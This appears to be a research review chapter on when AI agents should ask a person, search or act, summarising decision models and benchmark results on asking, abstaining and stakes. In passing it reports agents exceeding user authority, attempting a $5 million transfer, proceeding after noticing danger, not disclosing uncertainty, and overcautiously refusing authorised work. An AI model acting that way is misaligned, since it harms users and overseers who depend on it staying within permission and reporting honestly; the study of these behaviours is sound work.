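An agent can also leave the person's time for other agents by finding the answer itself. Wang and colleagues, whose sales-report and checkout agents appeared earlier, modeled this choice. Each agent has a task with one missing fact and may also have work that doesn't depend on that fact. In each period, it can search old records or do this other work. It can also submit a question, keep working or searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each.

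The agent doesn't know whether the records contain the fact. Let g be the probability that they do, and f the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

gf(1 − f)^k / (1 − g + g(1 − f)^k)

With g = 0.6 and f = 0.5, this falls from 30% for the first search to 21% for the second and 4% for the fifth, because each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't there.

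In their example, the agent has no other work. The penalties are 1 for each period of delay, 0.1 for each search and 1 for the person's time to answer. The person is available half the time, so the expected wait is two periods. Once the agent has asked, a successful search avoids both the answer and the expected wait, a total penalty of 3. The agent should therefore keep searching while the person is away as long as the chance of success is above 0.1/3, or about 3%, which means stopping after five failures.

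How long it should search before asking depends on the submission fee, the penalty for interrupting the person with a new question.

| Submission fee | When the agent should ask |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | At once |
| 3 | After one failed search |
| 8 | After three failed searches |
| 60 | After six failed searches |

At a fee of 60, the agent searches longer before asking than it would after asking, because a successful search can save the fee, but it still gives up after six failures. The next search has about a 1% chance of success, so it would save about 0.7 in fees on average, while the search and the extra delay would cost about 1.1.

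### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

An agent can do its other work while it waits for an answer, whereas searching takes time away from that work.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of finding the fact in a single search, the submission fee is 1, and the other costs are as before. If the agent has no other work, the expected cost is 3.1 if it searches first and 3.3 if it asks at once, so it should search first. If it has one period of other work, the expected cost is 3.60 if it searches first and 3.55 if it asks at once, so it should ask at once. The probability that the person has to answer then rises from 50% to 75%.

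The saving in this example is tiny, but the effect on the person's workload is common. When agents could search repeatedly, one more unit of other work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings Wang and colleagues examined. Letting agents withdraw questions sometimes had the same effect, because it reduced the downside of asking early. Wang and colleagues conclude that a low ask rate is weak evidence that agents are using human attention well.

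### Why the agents can't be ranked one by one

Wang and colleagues prove that when many agents share one person, no score based on each question's own urgency and difficulty always gives the optimal order for answering the questions.

In their counterexample, the person is always available. Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, but a search has a 75% chance of finding its missing fact. Task B has a delay cost of 1, and a search has a 10% chance of finding its missing fact. With only these two tasks, the expected cost is 6.100 if the person answers A first and 6.135 if they answer B first, so A should come first. Adding task C, which has a delay cost of 0.5 and which only the person can resolve, changes the expected costs to 7.650 for answering A first and 7.360 for answering B first, so B should now come before A.

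The order changes because A will probably find its own answer while the person helps B, which leaves the person free for C. If the person helps A first, B and C will probably both have to wait. A score based on A and B alone can't reflect C's arrival.

Such reversals are rare. In 3,942 random groups of three tasks, the third task changed the order of the other two in 2.0% of cases and changed the best decision in 0.8%. Simple scores may therefore work well enough in practice.

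For each pair of tasks, Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much the expected loss rises when the two share one person instead of each having its own. Suppose the person is available half the time, and two agents can do nothing until they get an answer. Each period of delay adds a loss of 4 for one agent and 1 for the other. The person should help the more urgent agent first. The other then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing raises the expected loss by 2. The method adds up these increases over all pairs and chooses the actions with the lowest estimated total loss.

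### How much pricing attention saves

Wang and colleagues compared their method with the exact optimum in 864 synthetic cases, each with three or four tasks. The method's cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it at worst. It cost 18% less on average than always asking about the most urgent task, 31% less than asking in random order, and 29% less than searching once and then asking.

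Most of that saving comes from weighing searching against asking for each agent, rather than from accounting for the other agents that need the same person's attention. A version that ignored the other agents was only 1.24% above the optimum, and the full method saved 1.1% compared with it. Accounting for shared attention matters more in larger groups. In a separate set of simulations, the saving over this simpler version grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

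The method also needs estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the person is available. When these estimates were wrong, its average gap from the optimum rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, though the worst single case was about 10% above the optimum. The simpler version did better when availability was underestimated.

In a case study, agents running on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver within an unstated time limit. They could search documents for the limit or ask a person, simulated by a script. Each figure below is the average cost over ten groups of four tasks.

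| Person available | Cost of a search | Prices shared attention | Ignores other agents | Always asks | Searches once, then asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

In the last row, a search costs 1.5 and has a 24% chance of success. It is worthwhile for the group because a successful search frees the person to help another agent, though not for an agent that considers only its own task. Agents that took this into account asked 3.0 questions per group instead of 4.0. They saved an average of 11.2% compared with agents that ignored each other. That estimate is imprecise because the saving varied widely across only ten groups, but the model predicts a similar 9.4%.

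The case study tests the coordination rule under favourable conditions, because the agents made no errors and always recognised whether a document settled the question. It also leaves out how people usually work, since many would check in occasionally and answer several questions at once.

### If the person can be wrong

Wang and colleagues, like Saketos and colleagues, assume that every human answer is correct, so h = 1. Lower reliability makes each question worth less but doesn't always change the ask rate. With ten folder agents sharing a reviewer, lowering h from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts the price of attention from 7 to 2 and leaves the ask rate at 30%, because the reviewer is still fully occupied. At h = 0.85, the agents should ask about only 15% of folders, and the reviewer has time to spare.

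Differences in the person's reliability also change which agent should get help first. If one agent is 80% sure and the person is 85% reliable on its question, an answer is worth 5 at L = 100. If another agent is 88% sure but the person is 97% reliable on its question, an answer is worth 9, so the more confident agent should go first. The value assigned to the person's attention should also reflect any loss of accuracy in later answers if the person tires, as in Turan's simulation.

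Unreliable answers also make searching more attractive, provided the records are right. In the example with no other work, suppose 5% of the person's answers are wrong and acting on a wrong answer is as bad as 100 periods of delay. This adds an expected loss of 5 periods to each answer. With a submission fee of 1.5, the agent should now search twice before asking instead of asking at once.

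## Do AI agents react to described stakes and to a busy human?

Language models usually become less willing to act when a scenario describes higher stakes or an irreversible action, as the basic model predicts. But the size of the effect varies greatly between language models, and they ask much less often when they carry out a task than when they judge someone else's proposal.

The most detailed evidence comes from *DelegationBench*, a set of 156 short scenarios. Each gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Most of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs, designed so that only one feature differs within a pair. Twelve pairs vary each of four features: the stakes, whether anyone can undo the action, whether the user asked for it, and whether other people will see the result. In one pair,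 the proposed action is to move a meeting to 3 p.m., and the user has asked either for that change or only for a list of conflicts.

Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba judged every scenario five times. The act rate is the share of trials in which the model chose to act, and the table shows how far it fell within the pairs.

| Model | Fall when stakes are higher (points) | Fall when the action is irreversible (points) |
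|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.0 | 63.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.3 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 15.0 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7 | 26.7 |

Across 240 comparisons (ten models on 24 pairs each), the act rate fell in 141, stayed the same in 98 and rose in only one. A lower act rate doesn't always mean more requests for permission, since the model could also refuse or ask for a fact. Across all the scenarios, requests for permission made up between 38% and 77% of the responses in which the model didn't act, depending on the model.

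Alarming words don't seem to explain the effect. Another 24 scenarios combine risky or mild wording with serious or trivial consequences. For example, the action is to "permanently delete" or "remove" either a disposable cache file or a thesis. Averaged over the models, the wording changed the act rate by 1 to 10 points and the consequences changed it by 1 to 94. The wording didn't matter more than the consequences in any of the six groups of scenarios.

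### What else differed between the scenarios

A review found that 13 of the 24 pairs that vary stakes or reversibility also change something else, such as whether the task can succeed or whether the user loses money for another reason. When only the pairs that change nothing else are counted, the effect of higher stakes drops from 41.7 to 12 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but rises from 46.7 to 76 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 65 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

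The flawed pairs therefore made Sol look more sensitive to stakes than it was and the Claude models look less sensitive than they were. The corrected figures are still rough because only 11 clean pairs remain for stakes and reversibility together, and the original pairs for each feature came from only three groups of similar scenarios.

A small effect is also hard to interpret. A model that already asks when little is at stake can't ask more often when the stakes rise. The same was true of the three computer science students who labelled the scenarios. Most of them would have acted in only 10% of the low-stakes versions and in none of the high-stakes ones, so raising the stakes lowered their act rate by 10 percentage points. The larger falls in the models' act rates therefore don't show that the models overreact.

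Agreement with people is a poor substitute for measuring the effect directly. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students' majority more often than any other model (73.4%), but its act rate didn't change on any of the stakes pairs. *DelegationBench* also includes a simple keyword rule, written after its author had seen the scenarios, which mostly returns "ask" when a scenario contains a risky word. The rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

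The biggest effect came from whether the user had asked for the action, rather than from its consequences. When the user hadn't asked, the models' act rates fell by 78 to 100 points. Most of the students would still have acted in 8 of those 12 cases, so the models were stricter than the students about staying within the request.

Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to what the models did. Pochampally and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of visibility and irreversibility in their user study, and called for an experiment that varies the two independently. *DelegationBench* does this for models, and irreversibility had a much larger effect than visibility. However, the students who labelled its scenarios would have acted in all the visibility pairs, so those actions may have been too harmless for visibility to matter.

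### Judging an action and carrying it out

*DelegationBench* also turned 48 of its scenarios into tasks for the models to carry out with simulated tools. Each model had to work out what to do without seeing a proposed action, and it could stop to ask the user a question at any point. Every model asked less often than it had when judging the same scenarios.

| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
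|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.4% | 5.7% |

The average fell from about 25% to 10%, and the models' ranking changed too. Flash-Lite asked the most when judging but the second least when acting.

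The experiment can't show why, because several things changed at once. The model no longer saw the action and had to construct it, the answer had a different format, and the instructions no longer mentioned permission. A follow-up varied whether the model saw the action and how it could ask, and found no clear effect of either. But it used new cases with written rules, and the models got almost all of those cases right, which left little room for a difference to appear.

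A questionnaire that shows a model an action and asks what it should do is therefore a poor way to estimate an agent's ask rate. The error carries over to any threshold calculated from the answers. Suppose Flash-Lite's cases were like those in the folder example, with h = 0.95 and p spread evenly between 0.80 and 1. An ask rate of 47.5% would imply a required confidence of about 0.90, which means the model treats a mistake as about 18 times as bad as a question. An ask rate of 4.2% would imply a required confidence of about 0.81, which makes a mistake only 7 times as bad.

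Questionnaires may still show which cases a model treats as riskier. Each model tended to use the proposed tool more often in the scenarios where it more often chose to act when judging, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.75.

The wording of the question also affects how often models act. *DelegationBench* gave each model the same 48 scenarios in five formats meant to be equivalent. Across formats, the act rate changed by at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. The change for GPT-OSS-20B was about as large as the change in its act rate when the stakes were higher.

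These problems arise when the model has to decide for itself whether to ask. When a written policy specified which actions needed approval, the three models tested chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time. Models also generally followed the user's answer. After a plain "yes" to a simple request for permission, they went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. In a separate test where the user refused permission, no model took the forbidden action in 268 attempts.

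### Reversibility and stakes when agents use tools

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested whether reversibility affects agents that are acting rather than judging. Each agent was asked to act on a record, such as by cancelling it, when another record might also match the user's request. The researchers then repeated the test with an action the user could undo. In one version, four of the 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible, and in another, three agents acted 29 to 38 points more often.

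Acting more freely when an action is reversible fits the prediction, but it is only sensible if someone notices a mistake in time to undo it. In the earlier example of a repairable mistake, the asking threshold drops from 23% to about 9% if people notice only half of the mistakes in time instead of 90%. In one condition with the reversible action, 12 agents went ahead at least some of the time, and 11 of them told the user about the problem in at most half of those cases. An agent that acts more freely because its actions are reversible should also be more careful to report what it was unsure about.

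*AgentAbstain* found less sensitivity to consequences. It tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, where the agent should complete one version and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The models held back correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of those that required only a report. *AgentAbstain* concludes that models don't treat changing the outside world as a reason for extra care. This evidence is weaker than a comparison of matched tasks would be, because the two groups also differ in other ways.

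One of its categories comes closer to varying the stakes within a pair, by changing an ordinary task into one with serious consequences. When a model had handled the ordinary version correctly, it held back on the high-stakes version about 52% of the time on average across the 17 models, with rates ranging from 10% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) to 77.5% (Claude Opus 4.7). However, each model attempted fewer than 40 of these pairs and tried each version only once.

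Very high stakes didn't always stop the agents. In one case, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. Agents also sometimes noticed the danger and went ahead anyway. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already shown the agent that reason.

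Another test, AuthorizationBench, measures how often agents exceed their authority. According to *DelegationBench*, it has 286 tasks based on 44 real cases, and agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. Agents that asked first exceeded their authority less often. Asking may be the reason, but these agents may also be more careful in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show how agents react to stakes.

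### An attentive supervisor and a busy executive

The basic model also predicts that an agent should ask less when the person's time is more valuable. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested this by removing important details from tasks and letting the agent ask a simulated user for them. The user was another language model that knew the missing details. In the relevant experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 100 such tasks three times each, with different descriptions of the user:

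- An attentive supervisor was sitting with the agent and waiting to answer its questions.
- A standard user was working on other things but was available to answer.
- A busy executive was occupied with other high-stakes work, and the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure.

Without any help, the agent passed 39.3% of the checkpoints that measured its progress. The table shows how much the user's answers added.

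| Description of the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain in checkpoints passed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive supervisor | 266 | 25.6 |
| Standard user | 241 | 23.8 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |

The agent asked the executive less than half as many questions as it asked the supervisor, and its questions to the executive helped more on average. It also asked more when it needed the missing detail more. It asked the supervisor 0.99 questions per attempt when the task reliably failed without the detail, and asked the executive 0.22 per attempt when agents could reliably infer it.

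The agent was less successful at choosing which questions to drop. With no description, it asked 80 fewer questions than with the supervisor and lost only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 per dropped question. With the executive, it asked another 62 fewer and lost another 6.6 points, or about 0.11 per dropped question. Those 62 questions were nearly as useful as the ones it still asked, which added about 0.13 points each.

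The experiment also doesn't isolate the value of the user's time. The supervisor's description included an instruction not to guess, and the executive's included one to make reasonable assumptions about minor details, so the agent may have been following those instructions. A cleaner test would specify how busy the user was and let the agent decide how that should affect its questions. The experiment also used only one model.

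Other results in *LHAW* suggest that the choice of model can matter more than the description of the user. On a set of software-repair tasks with missing details and no description of the user, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Being able to ask raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.2 solved at least once in three attempts from 69% to 91%. Sonnet solved 79% whether or not it could ask. Sonnet may have needed less help than GPT-5.2, but its own success rate was higher when the same tasks included all their details, so it still left some useful questions unasked.

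### Why the right direction doesn't mean the right amount

A description such as "busy" or "important" doesn't fix the numbers in the formula, so we can't tell from it how much an agent's behaviour should change. In the folder example, the right increase in the ask rate was anywhere from 9 to 74 points, depending on where the stakes started and how far they rose. Replacing a cache file with a thesis in a scenario could call for any increase in that range. Almost any effect in *DelegationBench* could therefore be the right size for some values of the stakes, competence and burden of asking.

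*LHAW* provides results for a rough estimate of how much the user would have to lose from each question for each ask rate to be the best of those tested. The estimate assumes that partial progress is worth a matching share of a completed task and that the small differences in the table are real. The rate with the busy executive is best if the loss per question is between about 32% and 40% of the value of a completed task. The rate with no description is best between 9% and 32%, and the rate with the supervisor is best below 9%. For a task worth an hour of someone's time, the rate with the executive is therefore best only if each question takes up the equivalent of about 19 to 24 minutes. That seems high for a short question, but an interruption could take up that much if it broke someone's concentration on important work. Pu and colleagues leave putting a value on the user's time to future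 research.

An agent can also change its ask rate by the right amount but start from the wrong rate. Suppose the stakes of the folder decision rise from 20 to 100 minutes. One agent's ask rate rises from 25% to 65%, which is optimal, while another's rises from zero to 40%. Both rates rise by 40 percentage points, but at the higher stakes the second agent loses an average of 6.4 minutes per decision, compared with 5.8 for the first.

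Tests give conflicting results on whether models generally start out too cautious or not cautious enough. In *DelegationBench*, nine of the ten models were more likely to act when the students would have held back than to hold back when the students would have acted. But *DelegationBench* also describes two tests in which models were too cautious. In AgentBoundary, models often refused authorised actions that looked risky, and in SteerBench-Work they wrongly held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through. The students' choices are also a weak standard for how much a model should ask, because when two students agreed on a response, the third chose the same one only 74% to 80% of the time.

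## Do AI agents react to stated costs and accuracies?

If researchers tell a model how likely it is to be right and how bad a mistake is compared with asking a question, they can calculate whether it should ask and score its choice. Words such as "busy" and "important" are too vague for this calculation. In most tests that gave numbers, models responded to them weakly or not at all, though two did much better when they could reason at length first.

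### Handing over a prediction

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, whether a hotel guest cancelled, and which of two films a person rated higher. Each prompt included a hint about accuracy, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model made a prediction, was shown it again, and then chose whether to go ahead with it or hand the case to a human.

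All eight models handed over fewer cases as the accuracy in the hint rose, but they differed widely in how accurate the hint had to be before they acted. The table gives the accuracy at which each model would hand over half of its cases. The human is always right in this set-up, so this threshold equals 1 − c/L, which implies a value for L/c.

| Model | Implied threshold | Implied loss from a mistake, relative to a question |
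|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | No finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite value |

The thresholds above 100% come from extending a straight line fitted to the data. According to that line, the model would hand over more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right.

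The prompts behind this table didn't include costs, so any threshold below 100% would suit some job. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would in effect treat mistakes as one-fifth as important, probably without noticing. Model size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Several of the models are small or old. Mixtral 8x7B dates from 2023, and the study didn't include the full-size GPT-5.

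### When the agent is wrong about its own accuracy

Without the hint, a model has to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred this estimate from how often each model handed over cases. If a model hands over 30% of cases both without a hint and when the hint gives its accuracy as 85%, they take its own estimate to be 85%. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual average accuracies were all between 75% and 80%. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case.

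GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some decisions about toxic comments.

In the folder example, errors in opposite directions increase the agent's loss even when they average out. Suppose the agent overstates p by 0.05 on half of the folders and understates it by 0.05 on the other half. Its average confidence is right, and it asks at the best rate, 65%. But its average loss is 6.4 minutes per decision instead of 5.8, because it asks about the wrong folders.

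Doubling the error in the agent's confidence also quadruples the extra loss. If the agent overstates p by 0.05 on every folder, the average decision loses about 0.6 more minutes. If it overstates p by 0.10, it acts alone on 50% of folders when it should have asked and loses an average of 5 minutes on each, which adds 2.5 minutes to the average decision.

The ask rate alone doesn't show whether an agent is overconfident or gives too little weight to mistakes. If the folder agent overstates p by 0.05, it acts without asking once its true p reaches 0.88, instead of 0.93. A well-calibrated agent would have the same threshold of 0.88 if it treated a mistake as only 14 times as bad as a question, instead of 50 times. Better estimates of its accuracy would fix the first agent, but the second needs correct information about the stakes. The two faults don't always occur together. Mixtral 8x7B overestimated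 its accuracy the most, yet it had one of the highest thresholds.

### Stating how bad a mistake is

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as handing over the case. At that ratio, a model should act only when its accuracy is at least 75%. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched this rule.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
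|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The jump from 64.7% to 87.1% makes GPT-5-mini's starting point look worse than it was, because the model did not have the cost ratio in the first row. The second and fourth rows are a fairer comparison, since both models had the ratio there. Between those rows, reasoning added 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 15 for Qwen. Without reasoning, Qwen barely used the ratio.

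These results cover a single cost ratio, so they don't show whether either model's threshold would move by the right amount if the ratio changed from 4 to 20. The runs with more reasoning also used only 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250.

### Robots that ignore the price of a question

Pathak and Krishna did vary the cost. When a robot arm fails in their simulation, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, either chooses a repair or asks the human.

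Their threshold looks more complicated than the basic one, but it has the same form. The robot falls back on its own diagnosis after a useless reply, so h = 0.80 + 0.15p. Putting this into the basic rule, (h − p)L > c, gives (0.80 − 0.85p)L > c, and therefore

p* = 0.80/0.85 − c/(0.85L)

The first term, about 0.94, is how often the human is right when they name a cause. The 0.85 in the second term is the chance that they name one. The same expression gives the required confidence for a reviewer who is 94% reliable but approves 15% of requests without checking, because in both cases the agent's own choice goes ahead 15% of the time.

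When an object slipped from the gripper, Pathak and Krishna's most closely studied models named the right cause about 32% of the time. The table shows what such a model should do if every repair carries a penalty of 1 and a wrong repair adds another 10.

| Penalty for a question | Required confidence | Expected penalty from acting | Expected penalty from asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
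| 1 | 0.82 | 7.8 | 3.5 | Ask |
| 3 | 0.59 | 7.8 | 5.5 | Ask |
| 6 | 0.24 | 7.8 | 8.5 | Act |
| 10 | None | 7.8 | 12.5 | Act |

The model should switch from always asking to never asking when the penalty for a question passes about 5.3, but none of the six models did. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked every time at every penalty. InternVL3's ask rate drifted from 97% to 77%, and Llama 3.2's stayed between 19% and 29%. Cosmos-Reason2 asked in 11% to 89% of cases depending on how the prompt was worded, but didn't respond to the penalty.

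A model that always asks makes the best choice at penalties of 1 and 3 but the wrong one at 6 and 10. If the test had used only one low penalty, this model would have appeared to use good judgment.

One version of the prompt gave the models the rule itself, which was to ask only if their chance of being right was below the calculated threshold, but this didn't help. Cosmos-Reason2 reported 100% confidence in every diagnosis of a dropped object, even when it answered that nobody could determine the cause, so under this rule it asked least. Qwen2.5-VL reported 50% every time.

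The models' apparent caution was also unreliable. When "cannot be determined" was the last option, Qwen2.5-VL chose it for every dropped object. When it was the first option, the model chose it in at most 6% of cases, and in one version the model picked whatever option came second in 33 of 35 cases.

Asking was still useful because these models were so poor at diagnosis. The four that Pathak and Krishna could assess reached 70% to 81% accuracy when they asked, close to the human's 80%. But this depended on the human using the same words as the list of possible causes. When the human only implied the cause, for example by remarking that the arm was straining, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54%. If a model is right 32% of the time without asking, that drop cuts the value of a question from 4.7 to 2.2 before subtracting the penalty for asking, so asking is no longer worthwhile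 when the penalty is 3. In practice, h depends on both whether the person knows the answer and whether the agent understands it.

Force-sensor readings were sometimes available at a lower penalty than asking a question. They showed why the robot had dropped an object, and four of the six models diagnosed these failures better with ten lines of readings than from pictures alone. With a penalty of 0.5 for reading the sensors, doing so was the best choice for four models when the penalty for a question was 6 or more.

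All six models are open and small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and each was tested on only about 35 cases per type of failure. Larger models might respond to the stated cost.

Neither study varied the human's reliability, so neither tests the prediction that an agent should ask a less reliable person less often. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the human as always right, and Pathak and Krishna's human names the true cause 80% of the time. Researchers could test the prediction in the robot simulation by keeping the penalty for a question at 3 and lowering the share of right answers from 80% to 50%, with wrong answers making up the difference. The value of asking would then fall below zero, and a model that is right 32% of the time should switch to acting.

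### Penalties for wrong answers

A larger group of studies lets the model abstain, usually by replying "I don't know", instead of asking a person. A right answer typically scores 1, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention scores 0. Abstaining gives up the 1 point that a right answer would earn, and a wrong answer is 1 + λ points worse than a right one. With h = 1, c = 1 and L = 1 + λ, the required confidence is

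p* = 1 − 1/(1 + λ) = λ/(1 + λ)

The model should therefore answer only if it is at least 50% sure for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, 90% for a penalty of 9 and 99% for a penalty of 99.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models guess too much because most tests used to compare them give no credit for abstaining. They suggest stating the scoring rule in each question, and tried this on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the required confidence rose, as they should. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than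 90% at a penalty of 9.

Other tests found almost no response to stated costs. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school mathematics, medical and science questions, with penalties from 1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time. With one point per right answer, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages 0.4 points at a penalty of 5 but −9.1 at a penalty of 100.

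Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also recorded the stated confidence of ten models. Neither this confidence nor the abstention rate changed much as the penalty rose to 100, and explicitly instructing the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. When the researchers applied the formula to each model's stated confidence, every model's score improved on a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, so the stated confidence contained useful information that the models had not been using.

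Even so, all ten scored below zero. GPT-4.1-mini reported an average confidence of 91% on these questions. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points, and following the formula can't fully make up for a gap that large.

It isn't clear why the four models in Kalai and colleagues' test responded more. They were mostly larger than the ones Wang and colleagues tested, but Mohamadi and colleagues also included large models. The questions differed too. Kalai and colleagues asked about obscure facts, and a model may find it easier to recognise that it doesn't know a fact than to spot a mistake in its own mathematics. All four models are older than some of those in *DelegationBench*, so newer ones may do better.

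The form of the choice also seems to matter. GPT-5-nano and Llama 4 Maverick readily handed cases to a human in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests but almost never abstained in Wang and colleagues' tests. In the first study, the models decided whether to hand over a case in a separate step after making their prediction. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes an earlier study by Wu and colleagues in which models also made better choices when they considered the decision separately.

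Models that respond to the stated number can also abstain too often. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain, much like the implied thresholds above. According to Moon, larger models in this study abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but GPT-4o, a model from 2024, abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Each question had four options, so even a random guess would be right 25% of the time, and GPT-4o should have answered them all.

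### More abstention without more judgment

Moon's experiments show that a change in wording can alter how often models abstain, which can easily be mistaken for a response to risk. He tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. At a required confidence of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%.

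But with that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the models abstained 5.5 points less at the higher threshold, the opposite of what the rule implies. They were also inconsistent on individual questions. A model that won't answer a question when it needs to be 50% sure shouldn't answer it when it needs to be 90% sure. Without the added line, the models broke this kind of rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and for one version the figure was 40%.

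To find out whether the models simply didn't know how accurate they were, Moon told them the probability that their answer was right. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers without being given a probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points, even with the added line.

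The same could happen with asking. If a developer adds "you may ask the user" to an agent's instructions and its ask rate rises, the agent may be responding only to the invitation. To find out whether it weighs the stakes, the developer has to keep the wording fixed and change the numbers.

### Training models to use the numbers

Mohamadi and colleagues built the penalty into training. They trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on mathematics problems, each with a different penalty. With no penalty, the model answered almost everything and was wrong 11.4% of the time. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 34% of problems and was wrong on 2.75%.

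Each of these versions has a fixed risk tolerance, which suits an agent whose mistakes are all about equally serious. An agent that both renames files and deletes databases needs a single model that adjusts to the stakes. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on varying penalties stated in the prompt, its abstention rate rose by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate versions.

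Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold, using examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at an easier threshold of 30%, which it hadn't seen in training. When trained on examples at four thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should. But adding an instruction to keep replies short made it answer 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%, up from 5%.

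DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had far more success by training a model to write out the calculation. Their version of Qwen3.5-9B reads the accuracy from the hint, works out the chance of error, multiplies it by the cost ratio and hands over the case if the result is above 1. They tested it on four sets of decisions with three wordings of the costs. It made the best choice every time in 11 of the 12 combinations and 98.3% of the time in the other. The film ratings were not in its training data, but the six cost ratios were.

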